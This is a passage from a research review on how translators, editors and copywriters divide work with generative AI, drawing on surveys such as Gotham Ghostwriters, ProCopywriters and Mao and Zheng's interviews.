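The early surveys are closer to the British poll. Only 34 of Rivas Ginel and Moorkens's 252 respondents, or 13.5 percent, had used ChatGPT to translate. *Translators' trust and distrust in the times of GenAI* reports that trust in generative AI for core translation tasks was generally low. According to AUSIT, Michael Farrell's survey of early 2024, with 425 valid responses, found that people who used generative AI did so mainly to refine their writing, and that few used it in place of MT and post-editing. In Slator's survey of April 2024, by contrast, translating the source text was the most common use of AI. But Slator also counted AI in translation management systems, so some of those translators were probably using MT.

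### Why the studies disagree about drafting

The Chinese interviewees drafted with AI, while the British poll's respondents did not. The difference cannot be due to better models, because the interviews took place in spring 2025, about a year before the poll.

Part of the difference comes from how the answers were collected. Mao and Zheng asked each interviewee at which stages they used AI and mentioned drafting as an example, so someone who had a model draft one job in ten could truthfully include drafting. Hebblethwaite summarised voluntary comments. A linguist who uses AI for both terms and drafts might mention only the terms, particularly if drafting with AI feels a bit embarrassing to admit to a professional body. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many people said outright that they do not draft with AI.

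The two groups also do different work. The institute's poll included interpreters and language teachers, who may have no translation to draft. It also included many people who do not use generative AI, whereas Mao and Zheng's interviewees were mostly frequent users who had agreed to talk to a researcher about AI. People who avoid it had less reason to volunteer. In 2024, Farrell tried to limit this kind of bias by keeping his survey out of forums about tools, so that it would also reach people who refuse to use AI. He explained this in *Survey on generative artificial intelligence*, a forum post inviting translators to take part.

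The languages may also matter. Chinese and English are among the languages with the most text for training models, so a draft between them is more likely to be worth correcting. *ChatGPT in Professional Translation*, the other study of Chinese translators, also found that they valued ChatGPT for producing drafts. But this may have as much to do with the Chinese market as with the language. Post-editing MT is already common in China, so many translators there are used to starting from a machine draft. Since nearly all of Mao and Zheng's interviewees were Chinese, their study cannot separate the two effects.

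MT may account for much of the remaining gap. A translator who drafts with DeepL and asks ChatGPT about difficult terms has handed over the drafting, but not to generative AI. AUSIT reports that in 2024, translators who used MT were more likely than others to use generative AI too, and that they had not replaced DeepL or Google Translate with it. The British comments therefore don't show that linguists write all their own drafts.

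The 83 percent figure is good evidence that some Chinese translators now routinely draft with an LLM, but it reveals little about translators elsewhere. The British poll shows that many linguists use AI without wanting it to translate for them, though it can't show how many. Asking the institute's members Mao and Zheng's question would settle much of the disagreement.

### Rephrasing

Translators have asked models for alternative wordings from the start. In Rivas Ginel and Moorkens's survey, 53 percent of the people who had tried ChatGPT used it for "inspiration", the most common use, and 41 percent used it for rephrasing. Translators in Farrell's survey used it to shorten and simplify sentences and to find synonyms and metaphors. The second-largest group of comments in Hebblethwaite's poll was about brainstorming and rewording, such as "finding ideas for alternatives or puns in marketing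 texts".

Asking AI to rephrase a sentence suits cautious translators because a bad suggestion does little harm. A translator who already has a usable sentence might ask for five alternatives, then use one, combine two or ignore them all. When AI drafts the whole text, the translator has to find and fix any poor passages before delivering it.

According to AUSIT's summary of Farrell's survey, translators used generative AI more to improve quality than to raise productivity, and only 28.8 percent of the users turned to it more than half of the time. In Mao and Zheng's study a year later, productivity was the most common reason for using AI, at 77.7 percent, although 67.6 percent also valued it when they were stuck. Translators' priorities may have changed, or the difference may come from interviewing people who draft with AI, who would expect it to save them time on drafting.

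Two of the translators Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed complained that ChatGPT is too creative in its suggestions and adds unnecessary words. A third, who translates religious and literary texts, called it "as bland as they come". Both complaints could be fair, because extra words that spoil a short text such as an app button may not make a sermon any livelier.

### Revision and judging quality

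Many more of Mao and Zheng's interviewees used AI to revise existing translations (31 people) than to get feedback on the quality of human translations without changing the text (19).

Mao and Zheng attribute the gap to experienced and specialised translators' doubts that AI is reliable in tasks that demand expertise. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that freelancers revise every job and may rarely need to assess a human translation. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

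Wang and colleagues interviewed six professionals for *CHORUS*, a study of an experimental translation tool, and their answers give a better idea of what people want from a model at this stage. All six had at least six years' experience, in fields from game translation to chip design. They said that they balance accuracy, terminology, fluency and style within the same sentence, and that some corrections matter more than others. Changing a term may be compulsory in a medical text, while flow may matter more in a text for consumers.

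Chatbots were bad at keeping track of such priorities. One translator wanted to tell the tool that a passage had already been revised three times and should stay as it was, but that the sentences around it could still be improved. Several also had to defend their choices to supervisors or clients, so they needed to know why a tool had suggested a change. In effect, they were willing to let the tool look for problems but wanted to decide for themselves what to do about each one.

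Wang and colleagues built their tool around this division. Each of its seven AI assistants checks one aspect of the translation, such as accuracy, terminology or formatting. The translator sees their suggestions separately and decides what to use. The researchers tested the tool with 30 licensed English–Chinese translators, who revised drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.3, sometimes with the new tool and sometimes with an ordinary chatbot. The translators finished 33.8 percent faster with the new tool, and their translations scored somewhat better on automatic measures.

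The experiment shows that the form of AI help matters, but not whether AI is faster than working without it, because the translators had AI help in both conditions. The new tool differed from the chatbot in its screen layout as well as its seven assistants, so the researchers attribute the results to the combination rather than to the assistants alone. The test also used single sentences, so the translators avoided much of the work of keeping a long document consistent.

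### Formatting and client contact

Fewer translators mention handing over clerical work, but they do so with few regrets. Eleven of Mao and Zheng's interviewees used AI to turn images into text, which helps when a client sends a scanned certificate. Seven used it to manage lists of terms. Two used it to align texts, pairing each sentence of an old translation with its original so that a CAT tool can reuse them.

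In 2023, translators were already using ChatGPT to change capitalisation, convert text between alphabets and write search patterns. One used it to create a program that strips formatting codes out of web pages, and explained in a post collected by Rivas Ginel and Moorkens, "I think Robots should do chores that we don’t like". Mao and Zheng's participants avoided AI for more complicated formatting, such as subtitles and formulas, partly because it handled them inefficiently.

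The studies have much less on contact with clients. Translators have used ChatGPT to draft or improve emails since its first year, and the people who wrote about this online were nearly always pleased with the results. None of the studies examined whether translators let a model negotiate a deadline or decide which questions to send to a client. The interviews suggest they keep such decisions. Two experienced freelancers told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that they turn down work that falls short of their standards, because their reputation depends on it.

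Clients often do not know which tasks a translator has handed over. In Farrell's survey of early 2024, 80 percent of generative AI users did not tell clients or employers that they used it, according to AUSIT. Some may have thought that searching for synonyms with AI, like using a dictionary, was not worth reporting, but that view is harder to hold when AI writes a whole draft.

### Manuals, contracts, adverts, games and novels

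The kind of text affects what translators hand over, but the evidence for this is mostly individual accounts, because none of the surveys gives separate figures for each kind.

Two of Mao and Zheng's interviewees let AI draft only general or straightforward texts, such as user manuals, and then edited the drafts. Manuals are the easiest texts for AI to draft because an instruction like "Loosen the screw" has few good translations, and a competent model will usually find one.

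Legal texts also have fairly fixed wording, yet translators are more careful with them. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* notes that no surveys of generative AI use among legal translators exist yet, but that evidence from the wider industry suggests they use it mostly in supporting roles. A legal translator interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues refuses to use LLMs at any point, to avoid confidentiality problems. This translator prefers to reuse earlier translations, since a legal term should stay the same from one document to the next and a model that rewords it each time is little help.

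In marketing, translators want ideas from AI more than drafts. A slogan that depends on a pun has no direct equivalent in another language, so a dozen rough suggestions may be more useful than one polished sentence. One advertising translator thought chatbots handled informal language better than CAT tools or machine translation, but some of Mao and Zheng's participants avoided AI for colloquial expressions and buzzwords.

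Game translators differ the most. Three of Mao and Zheng's interviewees found AI helpful for making culture-specific ideas readable, and the manager with the automated process also works in games. But the questionnaire lists game localisation, the adaptation of a game for another market, among the "complicated" tasks. Games contain both text that is closer to a manual, such as a menu with 300 item names, and text that is closer to an advert, such as a character's jokes.

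Literary translators have their own reasons to do the writing themselves. Earlier studies reviewed by Mao and Zheng found that some were sceptical of AI because they feared it would undermine the artistry of their work. One translator of fiction told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that Tolstoy should not sound like Dickens, and that style should not be sacrificed for accuracy. Publishers' expectations also matter. In June 2026 the dean of a Beijing translation school said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation, 樊 reported, though this does not rule out a machine draft that a translator has rewritten.

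What translators hand over generally depends on how far the original determines the wording of the translation. They can have AI draft texts such as manuals, where nearly all the wording is determined, and then correct the draft. For adverts, novels and other texts that leave the wording open, they tend to ask AI for ideas and write the sentences themselves. Contracts are the exception, because confidentiality and the need for consistency make translators reluctant to hand them over even though the wording is predictable.

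### Language and experience

A model's usefulness can change with the dialect or the direction of translation. One of the translators interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues found LLMs fair for translating into standard French but inadequate for Quebec French. Another found them adequate from Arabic into English but poor from English into Arabic. Each is one translator's opinion, and the article does not report which models they had tried. But the opinions fit how developers train models, with far more English text than Arabic.

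People may also be tempted to use models to work in languages they would otherwise have left to someone else. One of Mao and Zheng's interviewees added new language pairs by correcting AI drafts. An interpreter in Hebblethwaite's poll, who occasionally has to translate out of a native language, asks ChatGPT for ideas on terms and phrases but makes the final decision alone. The interpreter's method seems safer, but both rely on a model most in the languages where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

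The evidence on how experience affects translators' use of AI is mixed. Mao and Zheng's interviewees with less than five years in the profession valued AI as a way to learn, while those with ten years or more valued it for fine-tuning their language and extending their knowledge. Experienced and specialised translators were also warier of using it for tasks that demand expertise. In the survey, however, years of experience had no significant relationship with how much people used AI. There were significant differences by employment and gender, with in-house translators using AI more often than freelancers, and women using it less than men for complex tasks.

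Veterans and newcomers may still differ in how keen they are, because the analysis left out everyone who did not use generative AI. If older translators are more likely to refuse it, the survey could not have detected that. Chechelnitsky and colleagues describe seven of their 19 interviewees as "traditionals", who prefer dictionaries, pen and paper and their own knowledge of a subject. Yet the translator who compares answers from ChatGPT and Claude is one of the seven, and is over 65.

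A legal translator of the same age would not recommend AI to beginners, because "you have to know what you are doing". The worry is that people who start by correcting drafts never learn to produce their own. The newcomers who told Mao and Zheng that AI helped them learn might reply that it depends on what they hand over. A beginner who asks a model to explain an idiom, and then translates it without help, still practises the hard part.

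## Which tasks do editors and proofreaders hand over, and which do they keep?

Editors seem most willing to hand over mechanical work, such as checking consistency and formatting references, and least willing to let a model rewrite an author's sentences. There is less evidence on editors and proofreaders than on translators, and what there is on tasks comes from editors' comments, one small questionnaire study and a few tests in which researchers gave the same text to a model and to human editors. Surveys give some idea of how many editors use AI, but none seems to break that use down by task, as Mao and Zheng did for translators.

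### Copy editors and content editors

The clearest figures come from a Gotham Ghostwriters survey of 1,190 writing professionals in August and September 2025. It found that 33 percent of copy editors used AI at least sometimes, the lowest share among the 11 professions listed (Bernoff, 2025, *AI and the Writing Profession*). The share was 61 percent for content editors, the same as for all respondents. Content editors usually commission and shape articles or web pages, so their job overlaps with writing and marketing.

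| How often they use AI for writing, editing or research | Copy editors (about 60 people) | Content editors (about 95) | All writing professionals (1,190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 9% | 19% | 26% |
| Weekly | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| Sometimes | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| At least sometimes | 33% | 61% | 61% |
| Advanced users | 2% | 12% | 15% |

Advanced users work with AI every day and use it for at least six kinds of task each week. Copy editors also had the smallest share of advanced users, but 2 percent of 60 people is one person, and the 33 percent who use AI are about 20 people. Even if the 60 had been a random sample, the true share of copy editors using AI could be from about 21 to 45 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between copy editors and content editors, though both groups were volunteers.

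### The book industry and the editors' associations

The Book Industry Study Group and its Canadian counterpart, BookNet Canada, surveyed 559 people in the American and Canadian book trade in the summer of 2025. The respondents came from publishers, libraries, retailers, manufacturers and service companies, and some were self-employed. According to BookNet Canada, 46 percent used AI as individuals and 48 percent said their organisation used it, but there is no separate figure for editors.

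Individuals used AI most for administrative or operational tasks (24 percent), marketing (20 percent) and data analysis or reporting (20 percent), all ahead of editing. Among organisations, Publishers Weekly reported, editorial work ranked fourth, behind the same three uses. The third of these stood at 21 percent, so editorial use was at most 21 percent.

Employees of service companies used AI the most, and people working alone, including freelancers, indexers and authors, used it the least. Firms may find it easier to pay for a secure system and to spread the effort of learning it over many projects. They can also tell their staff to use it. Some respondents opposed AI but had to use it at work, while others liked it but had employers who banned it.

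The gap between organisational and individual AI use widened in the 2026 survey, which drew 771 responses. BISG's *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) puts the share of respondents whose organisation uses AI at 63 percent, while individual use fell to 38 percent. A change in who answered could produce this fall without anyone giving up AI. If the percentages refer to all respondents, about 257 of 559 used AI in 2025 and about 293 of 771 in 2026. The share would have dropped to 38 percent even if the original 559 had all given the same answers again, provided that only 17 percent of the 212 newcomers used AI.

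This is quite possible, because many authors seem to avoid AI. The Writers' Union of Canada's *AI use across the North American book industry survey 2026* (2026) invited writers and illustrators to take part. Among those who responded, 90 percent of freelance authors and 80 percent of freelance translators reported not using AI, according to a German blog post, Literatur & Technologie's *KI im Buchmarkt 2026* (2026). The figure for translators is far higher than in most surveys of translators, which suggests that this survey reached an unusually sceptical group. BookNet Canada had changed the survey after feedback on the first one, according to Quill and Quire's *Survey on AI use in book industry aims to capture overview*.

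The blog post also describes AI as still taboo for manuscripts and editing. That is hard to reconcile with the previous year's ranking, unless the "editorial" uses in 2025 were mostly tasks other than editing the manuscript itself, such as writing summaries and cover copy.

Editors' associations have published little about how their members use AI. Neither Editors Canada nor Britain's Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading (CIEP) appears to have released a survey on the subject. The Institute of Professional Editors (IPEd), which covers Australia and New Zealand, surveyed its members in July 2024. IPEd's *From the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence* publicly summarises their opinions and experiences as "varied", but only members can read the full report. A later notice with the same title announced a project with the University of Melbourne that combines an industry survey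 with a comparison of AI software and human editing. No results seem to have come out yet.

### Mechanical checks and references

Editors used software for mechanical checks long before ChatGPT, and some early figures combine that software with generative AI. For *Navigating the impact*, Al Sawi and Alaa (2024) emailed six open questions to 17 members of an Egyptian society of editors and proofreaders. They chose people for their experience and willingness to take part, and finished the study by September 2023. All 17 used what the article calls AI tools, but only eight used ChatGPT. Thirteen used Grammarly, which corrects grammar and style, and seven used PerfectIt, which checks consistency.

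The Egyptian editors used these tools as a second check for errors and inconsistencies they might have missed. Most also complained about accuracy. One said that Grammarly underlined correct phrases, and another had come to depend on a tool so much that it was easy to forget to check the style. These accounts come from 17 volunteers and concern the software of 2023, so they don't show how common any of these habits were then or are now.

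Formatting reference lists is an obvious task to hand over, because the style guide determines almost everything about the result. Andrew Hodges, one of five editors quoted in CIEP's *What might the future of AI mean for editors and proofreaders?* (2024), expected generative AI to save a lot of time on copyedits by formatting references and writing macros. A macro is a small program that repeats an edit throughout a document, such as changing every hyphen between two numbers to a dash. An editor can test a macro written by a model on one page. The macro will then make the same change every time, and the model doesn't edit the author's text itself.

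Editors need to check a model's work more closely when it formats references directly. If an entry has no page numbers, the editor wants a query to the author, but the model may invent plausible ones. This may be one reason why more people don't hand over the task. Among AI users of all professions in the Gotham survey, 51 percent used AI to find flaws and inconsistencies in their writing, but only 19 percent used it to manage or format sources, links and footnotes. Most of these users were writers, though, who may have few footnotes to format.

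By 2025, many editors accepted that AI could do the simpler parts of their job. *Shaping our future* (2025) published comments that IPEd had invited from members at its conference in Adelaide. One member wrote that generative AI could "already do so much" in copyediting and proofreading, but that it made mistakes. Another worried about how newcomers would get started when automation was taking over entry-level tasks. These comments are opinions about what AI can do, and they don't show how many members at the conference had handed over any tasks.

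### Summaries and queries to the author

An editor might use an AI summary to get to know a manuscript before starting, or to check a chapter's argument against its introduction. Even an early model could produce a rough summary. For *Ethics and the use of generative AI in professional editing*, Otmar, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave the free version of ChatGPT a literary short story by one of them, and it correctly identified motherhood, nature and the ocean as themes.

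To query an author, an editor has to notice that something is wrong and then ask about it tactfully. A model can help word the query at little risk, since the editor reads it before sending it. Noticing the problem is harder to hand over, as the test with the short story shows. A human editor at a literary journal said they could not tell what decision the narrator faced. ChatGPT gave 12 general suggestions, such as showing emotions instead of telling the reader about them "in some places", without saying which places.

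No study has counted how many editors let a model find problems or draft queries. Models have improved since that test and can now point to particular sentences, so an editor might reasonably ask for a list of possible queries and delete the bad ones. The editor would still have to decide which queries to send, because an author who receives 60 about a short article may stop answering them carefully.

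### Rewriting sentences

Sentence rewriting carries a risk that reference formatting mostly does not, because a model can remove every grammatical error and still change what the author meant. Suppose the author of a memoir, who learned English as an adult, sends an editor this paragraph:

> The doctors told my father not to smoke. He stopped, more or less, the week before he died. Nobody in the family has ever said it was the smoking, and I am not going to say it either.

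Asked to improve it, a model might return this:

> The doctors advised my father to stop smoking. He finally quit a week before his death. No one in the family has ever acknowledged that smoking was the cause, and I will not do so either.

The paragraph is now grammatical and reads smoothly, but its meaning has changed. In the original, the father only "more or less" stopped, while in the new version he quit. "Finally" adds a hint of reproach that the author did not write. The most serious change is from "said" to "acknowledged". People can only acknowledge something that is true, so the new sentence implies that smoking killed him, which the author refuses to say.

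The voice has changed too, from short, plain words and a dry "more or less" to the prose of a polite letter. A careful copyeditor would delete "to" in the first sentence, change "have" to "has" in the third, and ask whether the author wants to keep "neither", which is nonstandard but may be how they talk.

This example is invented, but Otmar and colleagues found similar changes in their test. When they asked ChatGPT to revise the story according to its own advice, it turned lyrical phrases into clichés. The original hinted at mystical beings under the water, but in ChatGPT's version the main character was "holding up a shiny fish". The researchers then asked it only to correct tense, spelling and punctuation in a later draft. It changed Australian spelling to American and padded lean sentences. It didn't mark its changes, so the researchers had to compare the two versions in Word to find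 them.

The test used one story and a model that was free in 2023 or early 2024. The story was only 2,375 words long, but it had to be entered in pieces of 300 to 500 words. Current models can read a whole book and are much better at following an instruction to correct only errors. *Editorial Intelligence Versus Artificial Intelligence for Literary Fiction Manuscript Development* (2025) also tested ChatGPT-3.5, so it isn't evidence about newer models despite its later date.

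How well ChatGPT edits a text depends a great deal on the instruction it is given. Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT do the same?*, had three experienced editors rewrite four business letters, then gave ChatGPT the same letters with three instructions. When told only to make the text "reader-focused", ChatGPT drew faulty inferences and introduced errors. It made no errors when told to write for readers at B1, the intermediate level on the European scale for language learners, and came close to the editors in readability and accuracy. The third instruction, which copied the editors' own working steps, produced worse results than the B1 instruction.

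The test covered only four letters, and a writer's voice matters less in a business letter than in a memoir. But the result is consistent with the memoir example, where "improve" lets the model change anything. An editor can hand over a rewrite more safely when they specify what should change and the author cares more about clarity than about particular words.

### Structural advice

Early models gave poor structural advice. In 2023, the Plain English Foundation, an Australian organisation, compared AI tools with human editors on the same executive summary. According to an event report by IPEd, the AI tools were acceptable at expression but did not address the structure, which the human editors improved. With the short story, ChatGPT recommended more description and a clearer ending, although literary short stories often leave details and endings open on purpose. It gave much the same advice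 on all three drafts, including the one a journal had already accepted, in which the human editor changed only a few words.

ChatGPT did better with narrower questions. When asked where the story should speed up or slow down, it named particular scenes. This is closer to how an editor might use a model now, to get suggestions on a specific problem. The old tests are weak evidence of how good those suggestions would be today, because models can now read a whole manuscript and compare its beginning with its end.

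Editors also have commercial reasons to keep this work. If they sell their judgement about a book's structure, they have little to gain from telling clients that it came from a chatbot. Hodges had been moving from copyediting towards developmental editing and coaching, which he expected AI to affect less. At the Adelaide conference, members wanted IPEd to promote structural work and analysis as the "high value" part of editing.

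### Why do so few copy editors use AI?

The Gotham survey found that content editors use AI more than copy editors do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if editors handed over mechanical tasks and kept structural ones.

One possible explanation is that copy editors are better than the tool at its main task. A marketing writer who struggles with commas gains a lot from a model that fixes them, while a copy editor gains little and may have to undo unnecessary changes. Some of the copy editors' comments support this. One who rarely used AI found it "unreliable, incomplete, and facile", and another who sometimes used it said it turned an author's voice into "corporate-friendly garbage".

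But a tool can edit as well as a copy editor and still be of little use to one. With the right instruction, ChatGPT roughly matched the editors on the business letters, but a copy editor still has to read the whole text, like a translator checking a machine draft. Many copy editors also own a program that handles consistency. When Intelligent Editing surveyed language professionals, those with little or no use for AI vastly outnumbered the early adopters, even though the company sells an AI editing product, Draftsmith. Content editors have more tasks for which a model offers something new, such as finding headlines or generating ideas for articles.

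Another possible explanation is that editors who object to AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. This could well explain the fall in individual use in the book industry survey, but it explains the gap between copy editors and content editors less well, because Gotham reached both through the same networks. If 61 percent of copy editors really use AI, the same share as among content editors, a result of 33 percent would require non-users to be about three times as likely to respond as users, with no such bias among content editors. That is possible in a group of 60 volunteers, but nothing in the survey suggests it.

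Ethical objections can also reduce actual use, even if there is no bias in who answers a survey. In the 2025 book industry survey, 31 percent of individuals said they were ethically opposed to AI. For a study published the same year, Pitluk, Wilson and Inman interviewed 15 editors at leading American magazines. According to BYU Editing Research, these editors widely saw generative AI as built on material taken unethically from others. Magazine editors do a different job from copy editors, but both work on other people's writing and depend on authors' trust. If many copy editors refuse AI for this reason, the 33 percent could be accurate, and even a tool that edited perfectly would not change their minds.

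## Which tasks do copywriters hand over, and which do they keep?

Copywriters use AI more than copy editors do. They use it most often early in a job, for ideas, headlines and outlines. Many also edit rough drafts written by a model, but they seldom publish a model's text largely unchanged, except perhaps when a company wants web pages in bulk. Most of the detailed figures come from people in related jobs, especially content marketers, who write articles and blog posts to attract customers to a company's website.

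### How many copywriters use AI

The best recent figures on copywriters come from the *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) by ProCopywriters, a British network for the trade. The survey was answered by 573 commercial writers early in the year. It found that 74 percent used generative AI in their work, up from 59 percent two years before, and 35 percent said a client, colleague or employer obliged them to use it. ProCopywriters' *Share Your Experiences as a Commercial Writer* (2026) also invited content writers and people who write the text inside apps to take part, so the respondents are a mixed group.

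*A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), the report on the Gotham Ghostwriters survey, gives a lower figure, with 60 percent of copywriters using AI at least sometimes and 23 percent using it daily. Only about 80 respondents were primarily copywriters, so even with a random sample, the true share using AI at least sometimes could be from about 50 to 70 percent.

Much of the difference between the surveys' results may come from their questions. Bernoff counted people who "rarely" used AI as non-users. Counting them as users would raise the share of AI users among all the writing professionals surveyed from 61 to 78 percent.

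### Ideas, titles and outlines

The Gotham survey has the most detailed list of tasks. Gotham, an American ghostwriting agency, recruited writers through its own network and more than a dozen newsletters, associations and companies. Respondents were 51 years old on average and had a median income of $91,200, so the survey mostly describes established writers. Josh Bernoff, a business author who designed and analysed the survey, excluded anyone who claimed to use AI every week for at least 19 of the 20 tasks listed. This was a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it may also have removed a few people who really did use AI that much.

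The table shows the share of AI users who use it for each task at least sometimes.

| Task | All AI users | Content marketing writers | Book ghostwriters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting titles or headings | 72% | 86% | 62% |
| Replacing a web search | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Brainstorming | 68% | 77% | 63% |
| Finding words or phrases | 68% | 71% | 57% |
| Generating text that the writer then edits | 63% | 71% | 54% |
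| Summarising articles or papers | 60% | 64% | 49% |
| Generating outlines | 58% | 68% | 54% |
| Finding flaws and inconsistencies | 51% | 56% | 48% |
| Generating ideas for articles or posts | 48% | 66% | 34% |
| Generating text published without significant editing | 7% | 8% | 5% |

The survey results have no separate column for copywriters, probably because only about 50 of the copywriters surveyed used AI. Content marketers are the nearest substitute, since the two jobs overlap and many respondents did some of each.

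Content marketers and ghostwriters differ most in how often they use AI to find ideas. Two-thirds of the content marketers who used AI got ideas for posts from it, compared with a third of the ghostwriters. A content marketer may need a new topic every week, while a ghostwriter's client usually supplies the subject of the book. The smaller gaps in the table mean little, because they are based on only about 155 content marketers and 80 ghostwriters.

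Another survey of marketers, by Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving websites' search rankings, found the same preference for early tasks. Ahrefs collected 879 responses for *AI in Content Marketing* (2025) between December 2024 and February 2025. According to its *Marketers Using AI Publish 42% More Content*, 76 percent used AI to brainstorm topics and 73 percent to create outlines. Only 22 percent used it to translate or localise content, which many marketers never have to do.

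These tasks suit a model because the copywriter can quickly reject a bad result. If the copywriter for the camping stove in the first section asks for twenty headlines, nineteen may be dull or wrong, but reading them takes a minute, and the twentieth may lead to something usable. An outline is also quick to judge, though a conventional one can make the whole article more like what everyone else has written.

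### Drafts and edits

The surveys give very different figures for drafting, largely because they define it differently. In the Gotham survey, 63 percent of AI users, or about 38 percent of all the writing professionals, generated text that they then edited. This text could be anything from one sentence to a whole article. Among the Danish communication professionals surveyed by TEXT, 49 percent used AI for first drafts, 35 percent for emails and 32 percent for social media posts, compared with 71 percent for research.

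The question with the strictest wording, about having AI write complete articles, produced the lowest share. Orbit Media, an American web design agency, surveys content marketers about their blogs every year. In the first 688 responses, reported in its *The Most Effective AI Uses for Content Marketing in 2025* (2025), 95 percent used AI in some way, but only about one in ten had it write complete articles. This was the least common of the nine uses in the questionnaire, although its share had doubled every year.

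The Danish figure suggests that drafting with AI is not limited to English. The respondents presumably write mostly in Danish, for which models have far less training text, but TEXT did not separate the results by language, and some of the drafts may have been in English. The respondents had worked in the field for 18 years on average, which may have made them confident that they could fix a poor draft.

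Copywriters may find drafting easier to hand over than translators do, because they work from a brief and some facts rather than an original text that the draft has to match. They still have to check the facts, but they can accept unexpected wording.

Only 7 percent of the writers in the Gotham survey, about 50 people, at least sometimes published AI drafts without significant editing. Roughly half of them were advanced users. Among all advanced users, 15 percent did so, while 90 percent generated text to edit. The true shares publishing without significant editing may be somewhat higher, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as significant and some may have been reluctant to admit skipping it.

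ProCopywriters' *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026) reports that nearly three in ten pieces of finished copy contained AI-generated content when they reached the client. This does not contradict the much lower figure of 7 percent, since the content could be one headline, or a paragraph that the copywriter had reworked. It does show that copywriters use models for more than inspiration, since a good deal of what the models write for them stays in the delivered text.

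Many content marketers also ask a model to comment on text they have written themselves. Suggesting edits was the most common use of AI in Orbit Media's 2025 survey, at two-thirds. But Nanji's *Is AI Effective for Editing Blog Content?* reports that only 16 percent of the full sample of 808 said they used AI when the survey asked how they edited their blog content. Most of those who asked for suggestions evidently did not regard the model as their editor.

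### The brief, the voice, the facts and the final wording

The surveys cover what people use AI for, but rarely what they refuse to give it. The tasks copywriters keep therefore have to be inferred from their comments, their worries and how much they edit AI output.

The evidence is weakest for the brief, since none of the task lists includes agreeing with the client on what a text should achieve. Copywriters probably keep this work. A model can turn a client's notes into a tidy brief, but it cannot supply what the notes leave out, such as the fact that a rival sells a lighter stove. The copywriter learns such things by talking to the client and noticing what is missing.

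Voice is harder to classify as a task handed over or kept. Half of the content marketers in Orbit Media's 2025 survey worried about inconsistent tone. Orbit Media's writer had to give a model more than 50 articles before it produced anything resembling the house style. In the Ahrefs survey report, Erika Varangouli, head of branded content at the recording software company Riverside, says that website copy, social posts and newsletters "require you to be you", unlike many blog posts.

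Some writers nevertheless use AI to imitate a voice. One ghostwriter who answered the Gotham survey uploads more than ten hours of interviews with a client, then has a model help with the outline and with matching the client's natural tone. This method requires a lot of the client's speech, which a copywriter starting a small job for a new company may not have. The ghostwriter also knows the client well enough to judge the result. Writers seem to decide for themselves whether a text sounds right, even when they use AI to imitate the voice.

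Writers commonly use AI for research, but many doubt its accuracy. In the Danish survey, research was the top use, yet 47 percent had low confidence in the reliability of AI output and only 9 percent had high confidence. A copywriter in the Gotham survey said ChatGPT had attributed a statement to a journal article but, when asked where the statement appeared, replied that the article did not make it. The worry may be easing as models improve. Orbit Media's *Blogging Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that 77 percent of respondents were concerned about accuracy in 2025 and that the share was 11 points lower a year later.

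Writers most clearly keep control of the final wording. Of the Danish professionals, 59 percent said they almost always edited AI output extensively, and another 35 percent said they did so frequently. These self-reports may be flattering, but they are consistent with the Gotham survey, in which few writers publish AI text without much editing. Copywriters are rarely named on the text, but the client can still hold them responsible for errors.

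### Web content in bulk

Careful editing takes a lot of time when a company wants a very large number of texts. If an outdoor shop needs descriptions of 4,000 products, a copywriter who spends 15 minutes on each will need 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. If a model writes them and the copywriter spends two minutes on each, the job takes just over three weeks. But two minutes is barely enough to read a description and glance at the data sheet, so most of the final wording is in effect the model's.

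The shop might accept this because few customers will read any one description, and they don't expect the page for a tent peg to be witty. Ordinary blog posts can be similar if their main purpose is to appear in search results, which may be why marketers hand them over more readily than a home page.

Marketers seem to be publishing more AI content. Allsopp (2026), in *69% of Marketers Are Publishing More AI Content Than Last Year*, surveyed 301 people for Ahrefs. Ahrefs has an interest in the result because it sells an AI marketing platform, and the 69 percent figure doesn't measure how much people edit the content. In the same year, Orbit Media found that almost every use of AI had become less common among its 1,042 respondents, although 92 percent still used it for something. Both findings could be true if marketers use AI for fewer kinds of task but publish more of what it writes. The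 difference could also come from the samples.

Orbit Media considers publishing "at scale" a mistake, at least for companies that sell to other businesses, but its surveys only weakly support this view. In 2025, 20 percent of all respondents said their blogs delivered "strong results", and those who had AI write complete drafts were less likely than average to say so. That group had only about 70 people, though, and each decided for themselves what counted as strong. In the 2026 survey, no use of AI was associated with better results.

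The findings on editing also changed within a year. In 2025, 24 percent of marketers who edited with AI reported strong results, the same share as among those with more than one human editor. A year later, those who used AI as their editor did worse than average, while those with a human editor did nearly twice as well as average. The 2025 figure for AI editing depended on about 30 marketers who reported strong results, so chance could account for much of the reversal. Companies that employ editors also tend to have more money for everything else, so it is hard to credit their better results to the editors alone.

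Some copywriters now correct the wording of text whose ideas and first draft came from elsewhere, a reversal of the usual division of work. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of 12 copywriters whose stories were collected by the journalist Brian Merchant. This copywriter had owned or hoped to build a business that employed others, and was now "relegated to someone who edits AI". Merchant was looking for people whom AI had harmed, so the stories cannot show how often this happens.

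### How much faster do writers think they are?

In the Gotham survey, 74 percent of writers who use AI said it made them more productive and 2 percent said it made them less productive. The average reported gain was 31 percent. Only 43 percent thought AI improved the quality of their writing, while 49 percent saw no difference and 9 percent thought it made their writing worse.

| Who answered | More productive | Better quality |
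|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 74% | 43% |
| Advanced users | 92% | 59% |

The Danish professionals were just as positive about productivity, with 82 percent reporting an increase and none a decrease. It is a little suspicious that nobody reported a decrease, but people tend to stop using a tool that slows them down. The same selection affects the Gotham figures, which also leave out non-users.

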